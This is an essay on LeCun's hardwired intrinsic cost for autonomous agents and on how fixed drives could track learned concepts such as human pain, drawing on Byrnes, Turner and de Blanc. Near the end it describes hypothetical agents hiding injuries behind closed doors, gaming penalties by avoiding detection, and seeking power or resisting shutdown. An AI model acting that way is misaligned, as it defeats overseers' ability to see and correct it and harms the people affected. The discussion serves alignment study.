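# Hardwired intrinsic costs in AI agents and the comparison with innate drives in the brain

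## The hardwired cost module and the drives it is modelled on

An intrinsic cost is a fixed component of an artificial agent that scores how bad the agent's situation is. The idea in this form comes from a design for an autonomous agent that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted as a manuscript on OpenReview in June 2022. The agent learns from experience how the world works and how to act in it, but engineers specify in advance what is good or bad for it, and nothing may change that specification afterwards. LeCun compares this fixed part with pain, pleasure and hunger.

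In animals, such motivations are called innate drives because their basic wiring develops without learning. For example, a child feels hungry without being taught, though it has to learn where to find food.

LeCun wants the module to include a liking for human company and a dislike of human pain, as well as a battery gauge and force sensors. These social drives make the comparison with the brain more than a modest engineering analogy. They are also difficult to build in, because engineers must finish the module before the agent has learned what a human being is, yet the module must later respond to people and how they are faring. A similar problem seems to arise in brains, since genes lay down the wiring behind parental care or sympathy well before the infant has any concept of another person.

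### The agent

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts by comparing how much practice humans and machines need. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a system that learns by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly. LeCun thinks humans need less practice because they have a world model, a learned component that represents the current state of the world and predicts the effects of an action. A driver with a good world model can predict a skid and slow down before the bend.

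Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the agent into six modules. The perception module estimates the current state from sensor signals. The world model predicts later states, and the actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory stores states together with their costs. The cost module, which does the scoring, consists of the intrinsic cost (IC), which never changes, and the critic (TC, for "trainable cost"), which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task at hand.

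The modules pass the state of the world to one another as a list of numbers called the latent state. The numbers get whatever meaning they have through self-supervised learning, in which a network practises predicting some parts of its input from other parts, without human labels. No engineer decides what each number stands for. In LeCun's preferred version, one network encodes, say, an early stretch of video, another encodes a later stretch, and a predictor tries to predict the second code from the first. Because the prediction is compared with a code rather than with pixels, the encoders can drop unpredictable details, such as the ripples on a pond. Training favours codes that carry a lot of information about the input and are easy to predict from one another.

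LeCun hypothesizes that a system of this kind, given enough video, would learn about depth first, then objects, then that objects persist when hidden, and, building on these, the difference between things that move by themselves and things that do not. If he is right, a concept like "person" will appear somewhere in the latent state, but no one will have chosen where. He suggests that designers can influence what the network learns by adding outputs and training them on variables already known to be relevant to the task. He does not connect this suggestion to the intrinsic cost.

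### One planning cycle

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy network maps the current state directly to an action, much like a habit. Mode-2 is slower and uses the world model and the cost. LeCun compares the modes to Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" (fast intuition) and "System 2" (slow deliberation).

1. Perception encodes the sensor input x as a latent state, s[0] = Enc(x), and the cost module scores it.
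2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model works out where the sequence would lead, one step at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor revises the sequence so as to lower F, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the total stops falling.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and begins again from what it now perceives.
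7. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable because of step 5. In a differentiable system, one can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. The actor can then adjust each action in the direction that lowers the total, instead of trying alternatives blindly. This works poorly when the choices are discrete (left or right at the fork), and the agent then needs some other search method. As LeCun acknowledges, control engineers have used the general procedure for decades and call it model-predictive control.

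Step 4 matters most for the comparison with drives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment provides the reward after the agent acts, so the agent can find out how rewarding a situation is only by experiencing it. LeCun's cost function is inside the agent and must score situations that have not happened and may never happen, using only the world model's description of them.

### The two costs and the weights

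The score of a state is the sum of the two halves:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each half is in turn a weighted sum of simpler terms. For the intrinsic cost:

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), with i running from 1 to k

Each ICᵢ is one drive, a fixed function that maps the latent state to a single number, and uᵢ is that drive's current weight. The critic has the same form, with terms TCⱼ and weights vⱼ. LeCun calls the cost module's output "energy" and describes it as the agent's discomfort. Pain corresponds to high energy and pleasure to low or negative energy. The agent's overall aim is to stay in states where the average energy is low.

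The configurator sets the weights on the drives, and changing those weights can change what the agent does, as an example with invented numbers shows. A delivery robot is low on charge and plans three steps ahead. It has two drives, a battery term that rises as the charge runs down and a force term that rises when something presses hard on its body. The short way to the charger leads through a crowded corridor, where the battery term is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 over the three steps and the force term is 0, 0.5 and 0. On the long way round, the battery term is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the force term stays at 0. With both weights at 1, the totals are 1.8 for the corridor and 2.1 for the detour, so the robot takes the corridor. If the configurator doubles the weight on force, the corridor's total rises to 2.3 and the robot takes the detour, even though the drives themselves have not changed.

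Letting the configurator reweight the drives conflicts a little with the idea of a fixed cost. If it could set a drive's weight to zero, the drive would remain in the design but no longer affect the agent's behaviour. LeCun recognises part of this danger. He recommends only simple reweighting for the intrinsic cost, because more complex modulation might make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But he sets no minimum for the weights. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. A component that nobody yet knows how to build would therefore adjust the part of the agent that is supposed to be safe from tampering.

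### How the critic learns

The robot's detour also shows why the agent needs a critic. Suppose the robot is standing in front of the charger after three steps on the long route. The sum in step 4 stops there, when the battery is at its lowest, and leaves out the recharge that comes next. Looking further ahead would fix this, but running the world model takes a lot of computation. The critic estimates what comes next with much less.

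It learns the estimate from the agent's own records. During planning the agent stores triplets in memory: a time τ, the state s(τ), and the intrinsic cost of that state. Later the critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost a little while afterwards, at time τ + δ, and adjusts its parameters to shrink the squared gap between that later cost and its own prediction:

‖ IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ)) ‖²

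If states in front of the charger have regularly come before a full battery, the critic learns to assign them a low cost, which lowers the predicted cost of the detour. LeCun presents this as the simplest scheme. More elaborate versions could predict a discounted sum of future costs, in which later costs count for less, or a distribution of future costs. The stored states may be ones the agent perceived or only imagined while planning.

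In LeCun's reading of emotion, pain and hunger correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome, correspond to the critic. The critic learns to predict intrinsic costs only from stored ones, so if a drive responds to the wrong thing, the critic will learn to anticipate that response, possibly very accurately. The configurator can also use the critic to give the agent a learned subgoal within a larger task.

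### What goes into the module, and why nothing may change it

LeCun's examples range from simple instruments to something close to morality. The last column of the table, added here to his list, gives the simplest source from which a fixed function could take the signal.

| Drive | What changes the cost | Plainest source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Rises with force overload and with dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings | Sensors for force, voltage, chemicals and heat |
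| Hunger | Rises when the power source runs low | Battery gauge |
| Standing and walking | Falls when a legged robot stands up | Tilt and joint sensors |
| Curiosity | Falls in new situations | The world model's own prediction errors |
| Agency | Falls when the agent's actions have an observable effect | A comparison of states before and after the action |
| Caution | Rises near fire and when the agent wields dangerous tools | A heat sensor for the fire, none for the tools |
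| Company | Falls when the agent interacts with people or they praise it | None |
| Empathy | Falls when people nearby show joy, rises when they are in pain | None |

Instead of giving an agent drives, engineers could program its behaviour directly, train it on an expert's actions, or let it infer the expert's objective from those actions. LeCun considers all three but prefers to write the objective and leave the behaviour to the planner. This takes less work, and he expects it to be more robust, because unexpected conditions can defeat a preset behaviour, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. The argument is sound, but it assumes that somebody can write the objective down.

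LeCun's paper covers the module's immutability in a single sentence, which says that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, since otherwise the agent's behaviour might collapse or there might be an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain the mechanism, but one is easy to see. Everything else in the agent changes to lower the cost. If the same process could also adjust the cost function, the quickest way to a low score would be to make the function return a low score for every state, and the agent would then have no reason to do anything. Fixing the function prevents this, but the function's input can still change, because it is the latent state produced by perception and the world model, and both of those keep learning.

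LeCun's design is a proposal. He calls the text a position paper, "not a technical nor scholarly paper in the traditional sense", and says that others had already proposed almost all of its ideas. He provides no working code for the intrinsic cost and no formula for any single drive. Near the end he lists what is missing from the design: whether anyone can train the world model from video, how the actor should search for good plans, how the memory works, and what exactly the configurator does. It is odd that the list does not name the intrinsic cost, since the whole character of the agent depends on it.

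LeCun is still pursuing the world model. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. Alex LeBrun is its chief executive. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, Observer reported. It hopes to sell systems for industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) described the company in October as building world models for industry.

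LeCun's confidence about safety has not weakened either. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That fits his 2022 design, where good conduct depends heavily on engineers giving the agent the right objective.

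### Innate drives in the brain

LeCun's parallels with the brain are brief, and he presents them as speculation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a fuller account of how fixed drives and learned knowledge might fit together in the brain. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. He puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this class, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls it the learning subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem.

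Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", the lines of code that meet particular practical requirements, such as attaching an extra form to a tax return from Texas. An animal's genome needs similar code. For example, when an animal is undernourished, the code should make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. Some of these circuits act by themselves. Mice apparently have a detector for approaching birds in the brainstem that connects directly to a circuit for running away, which makes sense because a mouse could not survive learning this response by trial and error.

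The steering subsystem's most important job, though, is to send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a squirrel's cortex learns things useful to squirrels and a human's learns things useful to humans, although their learning algorithms may be roughly alike. In an example he admits is oversimplified, the squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts and the human's for gaining social status. On this view, innate drives are the components of the reward. Wanting to get out of debt, by contrast, is a goal that arises when drives interact with a great deal of learned content.

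LeCun's agent matches Byrnes's account of the brain fairly closely. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering subsystem, and the world model and critic correspond to the learning subsystem. A large difference is how the fixed part gets its input. According to Byrnes, each subsystem has its own sensory processing. Vision goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and taste goes to both the cortex and the medulla. The fixed circuits therefore receive sensory information that hasn't passed through anything learned. LeCun's intrinsic cost has no direct sensory input and receives only the latent state. The two accounts also disagree about the amygdala, which LeCun likens to the intrinsic cost and Byrnes counts among the regions that learn.

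The division of the brain into two subsystems is Byrnes's own synthesis, though he notes that others, such as the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins, tell a similar story, and neuroscientists have grounds for disputing parts of it. It resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 70s, in which a reptilian core sits under a limbic system and a neocortex, each layer supposedly newer than the one below. That theory is now in disrepute because its layers match neither the functions of the regions nor their development in the embryo, and the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects the theory's evolutionary sequence, since he thinks both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old. He also disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who sees the brain's doubled sensory pathways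 as a sign of clumsy design by evolution, whereas Byrnes would deliberately build two sensory systems into a machine.

A more serious dispute is over how much of the brain learns from scratch. Chemical gradients mark out the areas of the cortex before birth, and in mice some unlearned reactions to odours run through the amygdala. Byrnes accepts that the learning regions have an innate architecture, so the cortical areas are consistent with his scheme. The odour reactions are harder to reconcile with it. But the comparison requires that some circuits for hunger, thirst or pain work without learning and act on regions that do learn, and this would still be true if the border between innate and learning regions were moved.

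### A low battery and a person in pain

One drive in LeCun's table depends on battery charge. The engineer who installs the gauge knows what its reading means, so the drive can be a single line of code that raises the cost as the charge falls. For planning, the module must also score predicted states, and a gauge can't measure future charge. The engineer can solve this by reserving a slot in the latent state for the gauge reading and training the world model to predict it. LeCun suggests a separate model of the agent's own body, arguing that an agent is easier to predict than the world around it.

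No sensor directly measures another person's pain. An agent has to infer it from evidence such as a cry, a limp, an unusual silence, or a remark that only a friend would understand, and an actor can fake most of these. A good world model might still learn to represent pain, because people in pain behave differently and the model's task is to predict what happens next. But that representation would be a pattern across the latent state, and it would form long after the engineers had finished the intrinsic cost. They therefore could not have known in advance which numbers in the latent state the fixed cost function should read.

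Researchers call the missing step grounding, which means connecting a fixed signal or circuit to the thing in the world, or the learned concept, that it is meant to track. The gauge does this for the battery, but for the person in pain, LeCun says what the drive should respond to without explaining how the response would come about.

A connection that works at first can also fail later. In the study of animal behaviour, a supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated object that sets off an innate response more strongly than the natural one does. In ecology, an evolutionary trap is a changed environment in which a cue that once guided an animal well now leads it to a harmful choice. The nearest term in machine learning is the out-of-distribution input, which is unlike any that engineers used to train or select a detector. If a cost term for human pain were tuned on pictures of grimacing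 faces, a person in pain with a neutral expression would be such an input.

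## Why a fixed cost cannot simply name a learned concept

A programmer who wants a function to respond to a quantity normally specifies where that quantity is stored, for example in the third entry of a list. A fixed cost for human pain would need a similar address in the latent state, but no such address exists yet when engineers build the module. They can't copy the address from one trained agent to the next, because training from different random weights may put the pattern for pain somewhere else.

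Even if the engineers install the cost after the pattern has formed, the pattern can still change as the world model keeps learning.

### A rotation that leaves the training error unchanged

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. The latent state consists of two numbers, and the encoder turns a scene in which someone has trapped a hand in a door into (1, 0). The engineers have found that the first number tracks human pain, so they fix the cost as

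IC(s) = s₁

and the trapped hand costs 1. From the moment before, the world model had predicted (0.8, 0.1) for this scene. The squared prediction error is therefore 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

Now let further training turn every latent state by 90 degrees anticlockwise. The rotation R takes (s₁, s₂) to (−s₂, s₁), and the new encoder is Enc*(x) = R Enc(x). The predictor changes along with it. It undoes the turn, predicts as before, and turns the result:

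Pred*(s, a) = R Pred(R⁻¹s, a)

When the new predictor receives a state from the new encoder, R⁻¹ and R cancel:

Pred*(Enc*(x), a) = R Pred(R⁻¹R Enc(x), a) = R Pred(Enc(x), a)

Writing x′ for the next input, the new squared error is

‖Enc*(x′) − Pred*(Enc*(x), a)‖² = ‖R[Enc(x′) − Pred(Enc(x), a)]‖² = ‖Enc(x′) − Pred(Enc(x), a)‖²

The last step holds because a rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length. The scene is now (0, 1), the prediction is (−0.1, 0.8), and the error is still 0.05. The agent predicts exactly as well as before, but IC(0, 1) = 0, so the trapped hand no longer has an intrinsic cost.

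Other scenes also get the wrong cost. If the encoder used to map a dripping tap to (0, 1), with a cost of 0, it now maps the tap to (−1, 0), with a cost of −1. Negative cost is LeCun's equivalent of pleasure, so the agent would start to favour plans that lead to dripping taps.

The critic can adapt to the new code, but only by learning to treat trapped hands as harmless. The right cost after the rotation is IC(R⁻¹s), but an immutable module cannot be changed to compute it.

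The algebra shows only that the rotation does not increase the prediction error, not that a trained network will rotate, let alone by a quarter turn. How far real networks drift has to be measured. But further training can also change a network more severely than a rotation, which preserves all the information. It can split a concept in two or merge it with a neighbour, and then no simple correction would restore the old cost.

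### Which training penalties hold the code in place

Designers never train such a model on prediction error alone, because the encoder could then make prediction perfect by giving every scene the same, useless code. They add regularisers, extra penalties that favour some codes over others. A penalty's formula determines whether it also prevents rotations of the code.

| Training term | Rotation by any angle | Rotation by 90 degrees, as in the example |
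|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | Free | Free |
| Weight decay (sum of squared weights) | Free if the layers next to the latent state are linear | Free on the same condition |
| Pull towards a round Gaussian cloud of codes | Free | Free |
| Penalties on low variance and on correlation between coordinates | Free if the coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, otherwise usually not | Free |
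| Sparsity (sum of absolute values) | Usually changes the penalty | Free |
| Distance from an earlier version's codes | Penalised | Penalised |

The variance and correlation penalties used in the type of method LeCun's paper favours can fix the axes of the latent state, as can sparsity penalties. But they treat all axes alike, so they don't determine which axis a concept will occupy, and a cost that reads the first coordinate may read the wrong concept. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1. A turn of 45 degrees gives both a variance of 2.5 and creates a covariance of 1.5 between them, which increases the penalty. A turn of 90 degrees only swaps the two variances and leaves the penalty unchanged. Sparsity behaves similarly. The absolute values in (1, 0) add up to 1. After a turn of 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and add up to about 1.4, and after 90 degrees they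 become (0, 1) and add up to 1 again.

Penalising distance from the old codes would work, but it would also penalise every change an agent has to make in how it represents people as it comes to understand them better.

A slot reserved for a sensor, such as the battery gauge, fixes only one axis. Designers would have to fix n − 1 independent directions to rule out every rotation in a latent state of n numbers. If the state had 1,000 numbers and ten of them were sensor slots, the other 990 could still rotate among themselves. Those rotations would not affect the battery drive, but they could break the empathy drive because it depends on the learned numbers.

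### Could the world model learn slowly enough?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tried to work out how an engineer might build LeCun's social drives. He guessed that people would rate video frames on questions such as "Is a human in pain right now?", a network would learn the ratings, and the engineers would freeze the network inside the cost module. A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent variables, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this would make the rating harder, because the latent variables also reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically good but is in distress, the right score may depend on which of the two the agent is thinking about. He also asked how an immutable module could work on variables that self-supervised learning keeps changing,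 and said he was confused about how LeCun meant this to work.

Roman Leventov, who had commented on drafts of Byrnes's post, replied that immutability is a matter of degree. In his view, an immutable module is one that learns very slowly, as engineers change it between versions of the system. If the world model also learned slowly, the critic, any tools for interpreting the agent, and people's understanding of it would have time to keep up. He suggested that the world model's high-level concepts should stay fixed within a version and perhaps change little over any five years, which he thought was the shortest realistic time for society to adjust to a new kind of mind.

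The rotation example shows how often engineers would have to refit the cost. If the code has turned by an angle θ since the last fit, the cost assigned to the trapped hand is cos θ. To keep that cost above 0.9, engineers must refit it before the code has turned by about 25 degrees. At one degree a month, they would have to refit it every two years, which seems manageable. So part of Leventov's reply is right. Engineers can freeze a world model, find the pattern for pain in it, and install a cost that suits that version.

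But a cost that nobody refits will fail at any steady rate of turning. At one degree a month, the cost assigned to the trapped hand falls to zero after seven and a half years. Slower learning postpones the failure, and only a completely frozen world model prevents it. Leventov in effect accepts this, because he expects engineers to update the intrinsic cost along with the world model between versions. LeCun, however, ruled out changes to the intrinsic cost from outside as well as through learning. Under Leventov's scheme, the agent's good conduct would depend on who refits the cost and which examples of pain they use.

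The scheme also reduces the world model's ability to learn new things about as quickly as people do, which is part of why LeCun wanted one. Leventov would slow down only the upper levels of the model, but those take their input from the lower ones. If the code rotates at a lower level, a frozen upper level has the same problem as the frozen cost, and designers must either freeze the lower level too or let the upper one relearn. Slowing the upper levels also doesn't help at the start, when the model has to learn fast and contains no concept of a person to protect.

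*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) adds an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's architecture. The controller would track how much the social drives contribute to the agent's plans compared with drives for power or resources, and would trigger replanning when the balance looked unusual. This presupposes that the social drives respond to the right things, so it does not solve the problem that the code for a learned concept changes during training. Leventov also concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the "immutable" cost. He further proposes that parts of the critic judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and other disciplines, to which Byrnes replied that he did not have even a vague idea what code would do this. Leventov also suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into human-readable text. He did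 not know how to get their training started alongside the critic's, but doubted that the difficulty was insurmountable.

### What a genome can specify

Most children come to care about other people even though their cortex learns quickly for years, so the brain can hardly be relying on slow learning to achieve this. Yet the genome, like LeCun's engineers, seems unable to simply name a learned concept in a fixed cost.

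Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides and can hold at most about 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, or some 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. His rounded figures give a slightly smaller factor, about 460,000, but the genome would still be far too small.

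The roundworm *C. elegans* is at the other extreme, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. By the same arithmetic, its wiring list would fill only about 7 kilobytes, and worms of an inbred strain have largely the same wiring. In mammals, according to Zador, the genome must instead contain rules for wiring. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. Rules can also prepare the brain to learn things that the genome does not specify. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the tendency to make maps is innate, while the map itself depends on the place.

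*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's connection strengths, using two nested loops, one for evolution and one for learning. Compression favours simple circuit patterns that can be reused in many places, and a detector for one particular adult concept does not look like such a pattern.

Zador was arguing that much of animal behaviour is innate, against AI researchers who expected learning to do nearly everything. His calculation doesn't rule out an innate drive for any particular concept. Singling out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes only 37 bits, which a genome can easily hold. But the genome contains no information about which neurons will come to represent another person's pain in a particular brain, and a larger genome would not supply it.

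### Turner's argument and its critics

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes the argument about location directly in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write a program in advance that will find it and count the trees the AI believes exist. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle. The cortex probably starts out random, so the concept of death will not form at a predictable "neural address", and the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person is thinking about death. He draws the same conclusion for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, seeking power, and other people's status.

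Turner makes an exception for what the senses supply directly. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so the genome could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers reward. He concludes that the hardwired part of human motivation is fairly simple, and that values such as caring about others grow out of it through learning. But he leaves open the possibility that evolution solved the problem, either in a way that engineers could copy or in a way that they could not.

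Commenters on Turner's essay disputed that the genome cannot access a learned concept just because it cannot predict where the brain will store it. One suggested that the genome could store a few compressed examples of trees, and the brain could later look for the neuron that responds to them most strongly, without needing an address. Another pointed to imprinting, in which a chick's crude innate detector for large moving things nearby usually picks out its mother and so guides the learning of who she is. Turner thought the stored examples were possible in theory but unlikely to work in practice. He answered that imprinting relies on sensory signals, which he had already exempted from his claim. That answer is fair, but it narrows his thesis considerably, because a drive may need only a sensory signal that steers learning towards the right concept.

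Another objection is that if the cortex learns to predict the state of the body, among other things, its concepts connect with older brain circuits as they form. Animals had these circuits, which regulate hunger, danger and mating, long before the cortex evolved. For example, the sight of a threatening man with a weapon triggers older fear circuits, and the cortex learns to expect this. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts. The objection is more convincing for fear of an attacker, who can hurt the observer, than for compassion. For compassion, the observer's body would first have to react to someone else's injury, and that reaction is what needs explaining.

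One commenter's proposal closely resembles the rotation example. If the distances between concepts are much the same in everyone, they fix the location of every concept "up to rotation", and low-level sensations whose locations are known in advance then fix the angle. This works mathematically if there are enough of these anchors and the distances match from one brain to the next. Turner rejects the idea because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit wired to the usual relative location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. The commenter answered that a different physical layout need not mean a different organisation of concepts. That doubt seems reasonable, because Turner's example is strong evidence against a fixed location in the tissue but weaker evidence against a fixed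 set of relations.

Several readers thought the wording too strong, and one noted that people might disagree about whether a method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory, Turner's wider research programme, using behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour. Inherited differences in values would show that genes affect values, which Turner never denied, but not how they do so. A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a sharper test, which is to look for a gene whose only effect, apart from any that a brain scan might show, is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would be good evidence that genes can control single concepts, though it would be hard to prove that it had no other effects.

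Turner at first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at less than 4%, then 8%, then 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, because a new training technique called gradient routing had shown that designers can influence roughly where in a network something is learned. He did not claim that genomes do this, but if they can, the location of a learned concept is partly predictable and the title of his essay is too strong.

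### Two older problems

Researchers in this debate often speak of a "symbol grounding problem", a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced in 1990 for a different problem. A computer that manipulates symbols by rule may produce sensible text, but the meaning seems to come from the people who read it. Harnad asked how the meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts. He compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown words.

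Harnad's own answer was to connect a basic set of symbols to perception. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), these symbols are grounded by internal representations, some of which resemble the sensory input while others pick out the features that members of a category share. The system builds the remaining symbols by combining the basic ones. Philosophers have since disputed how to state the problem, and *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) examines rival versions by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels before offering another. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's version concerns only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols.

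LeCun's agent could meet Harnad's requirement for meaning and still have the problem of the fixed cost. Its concepts come from video, so they have the link with perception that the dictionary lacks. It might recognise pain better than most people do and accurately predict what a person in pain will do next, while its intrinsic cost stayed at zero. Conversely, a battery drive can work in a machine that understands nothing about batteries. Even with an answer to Harnad's question of how a representation gets its meaning, the designer of an intrinsic cost would still need a way for a separate, unchanging component to find that representation.

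Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, his term for the model of the world it uses for prediction. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything in the model.

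De Blanc leaves the goal unchanged and adds a translation between the models. If U is the utility function on the old model O₀, and φ maps states of the new model O₁ to states of O₀, the agent can evaluate a new state s as U(φ(s)). To find φ, he compares the structure of the two models and ignores the states' labels. Under a good translation, the models respond similarly to every action and make nearly the same predictions about sensory input.

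De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave the right-hand square a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as common sense suggests. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

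In the rotation example the translation is φ = R⁻¹, and IC(φ(0, 1)) = IC(1, 0) = 1, so the trapped hand again has a cost of 1 without any change to the cost function. But the translation has to change whenever the code does, so a learning error or tampering could corrupt the translation instead. De Blanc also starts from a model that the programmers wrote and understood, and on which they had already defined the goal. LeCun's engineers have no such starting point, because the agent's earliest code is random and they may not be able to interpret its later ones. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that the brain might have a starting point, a coarse hardwired world model that already includes other humans and that learning only refines.

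A designer can avoid translation altogether by defining the goal on the possible sequences of sensory input, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter did this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc notes that animals rely partly on something similar, but he finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. An empathy drive of this kind could respond to the sound of a cry through a microphone with a fixed place in the system, but it would respond just as strongly to a recording.

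## Proposed ways to connect fixed costs to learned concepts

Unlike the latent state, a microphone delivers its signal at a place that engineers know and further learning cannot change. The simplest proposal is therefore to have the fixed cost read only such sensors and have the critic learn which concepts matter. Engineers could also train a classifier on human judgements and freeze it inside the cost module, build in a crude detector that teaches a better one, or refit the cost whenever the world model changes. These methods can cover more of LeCun's list than a sensor can, but they are less reliable or give up part of the immutability he asked for.

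### Body sensors and a learned critic

Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost depends only on its battery gauge. The cost function contains no concept of a charger, but the robot can learn to seek chargers because its critic learns which states come before a full battery. If further training changes how the world model represents chargers, the critic's estimates will be wrong for a while. This does little lasting harm because the critic is the part that has to recognize chargers, and it can learn the new representation while the gauge still supplies correct targets.

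With enough experience, the critic could attach a low cost to an extension cable, a paid electricity bill or the goodwill of the person who keeps the key to the charging room. The concept only has to help predict a later reading of the intrinsic cost.

Another person's pain would also matter to the robot only to the extent that it helped predict the robot's own sensor readings. Engineers could try to link the two by triggering the robot's pain sensor whenever they see it hurt someone, but the sensor would then respond only to the harm they see. Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), illustrates this flaw with the example of lying. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects.

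In a hypothetical example, engineers impose a cost of 1 for each injury they see, and they see 90% of injuries in the open and 5% of those behind a closed door. The critic learns to expect a cost of 0.9 for an injury in the open and 0.05 for one behind the door. If avoiding an injury takes extra battery power with a cost of 0.3, the robot will avoid it in the open and accept it behind the door. The robot may also learn to close the door, because doing so lowers the expected cost of an injury.

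Bodily drives might even set an agent against the people around it, as Byrnes argues for three of the drives LeCun names. If a robot with a hunger drive foresees that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to or, better, to arrange to recharge without asking. A robot with a pain drive has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious robot has a reason to make sure that nobody can keep it from new experiences. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, in which very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and prevent others from changing its goals. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

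Byrnes doubts that leaving out the three drives would solve the problem. He thinks an agent may not learn well enough to work at all without curiosity, and an agent that wanted only to design a better solar cell would have the same reasons to seek control. He also doubts that treating machines well would be enough. Human employees feel hunger, pain and curiosity and are often delightful, but he argues that they also have kindness and respect for norms, whereas sociopaths feel hunger and pain too and do not become kind when treated kindly.

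His argument shows that such a motive would exist, but not how strong it would be. The delivery robot that plans three steps ahead cannot plan a takeover of the charging room. The motive becomes more important as an agent plans further ahead and has more options, and LeCun wants the world model to make long-range planning possible. If the body drives stay, something else in the cost module has to outweigh them, and LeCun's candidates are the social drives that no sensor can supply.

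### A frozen classifier

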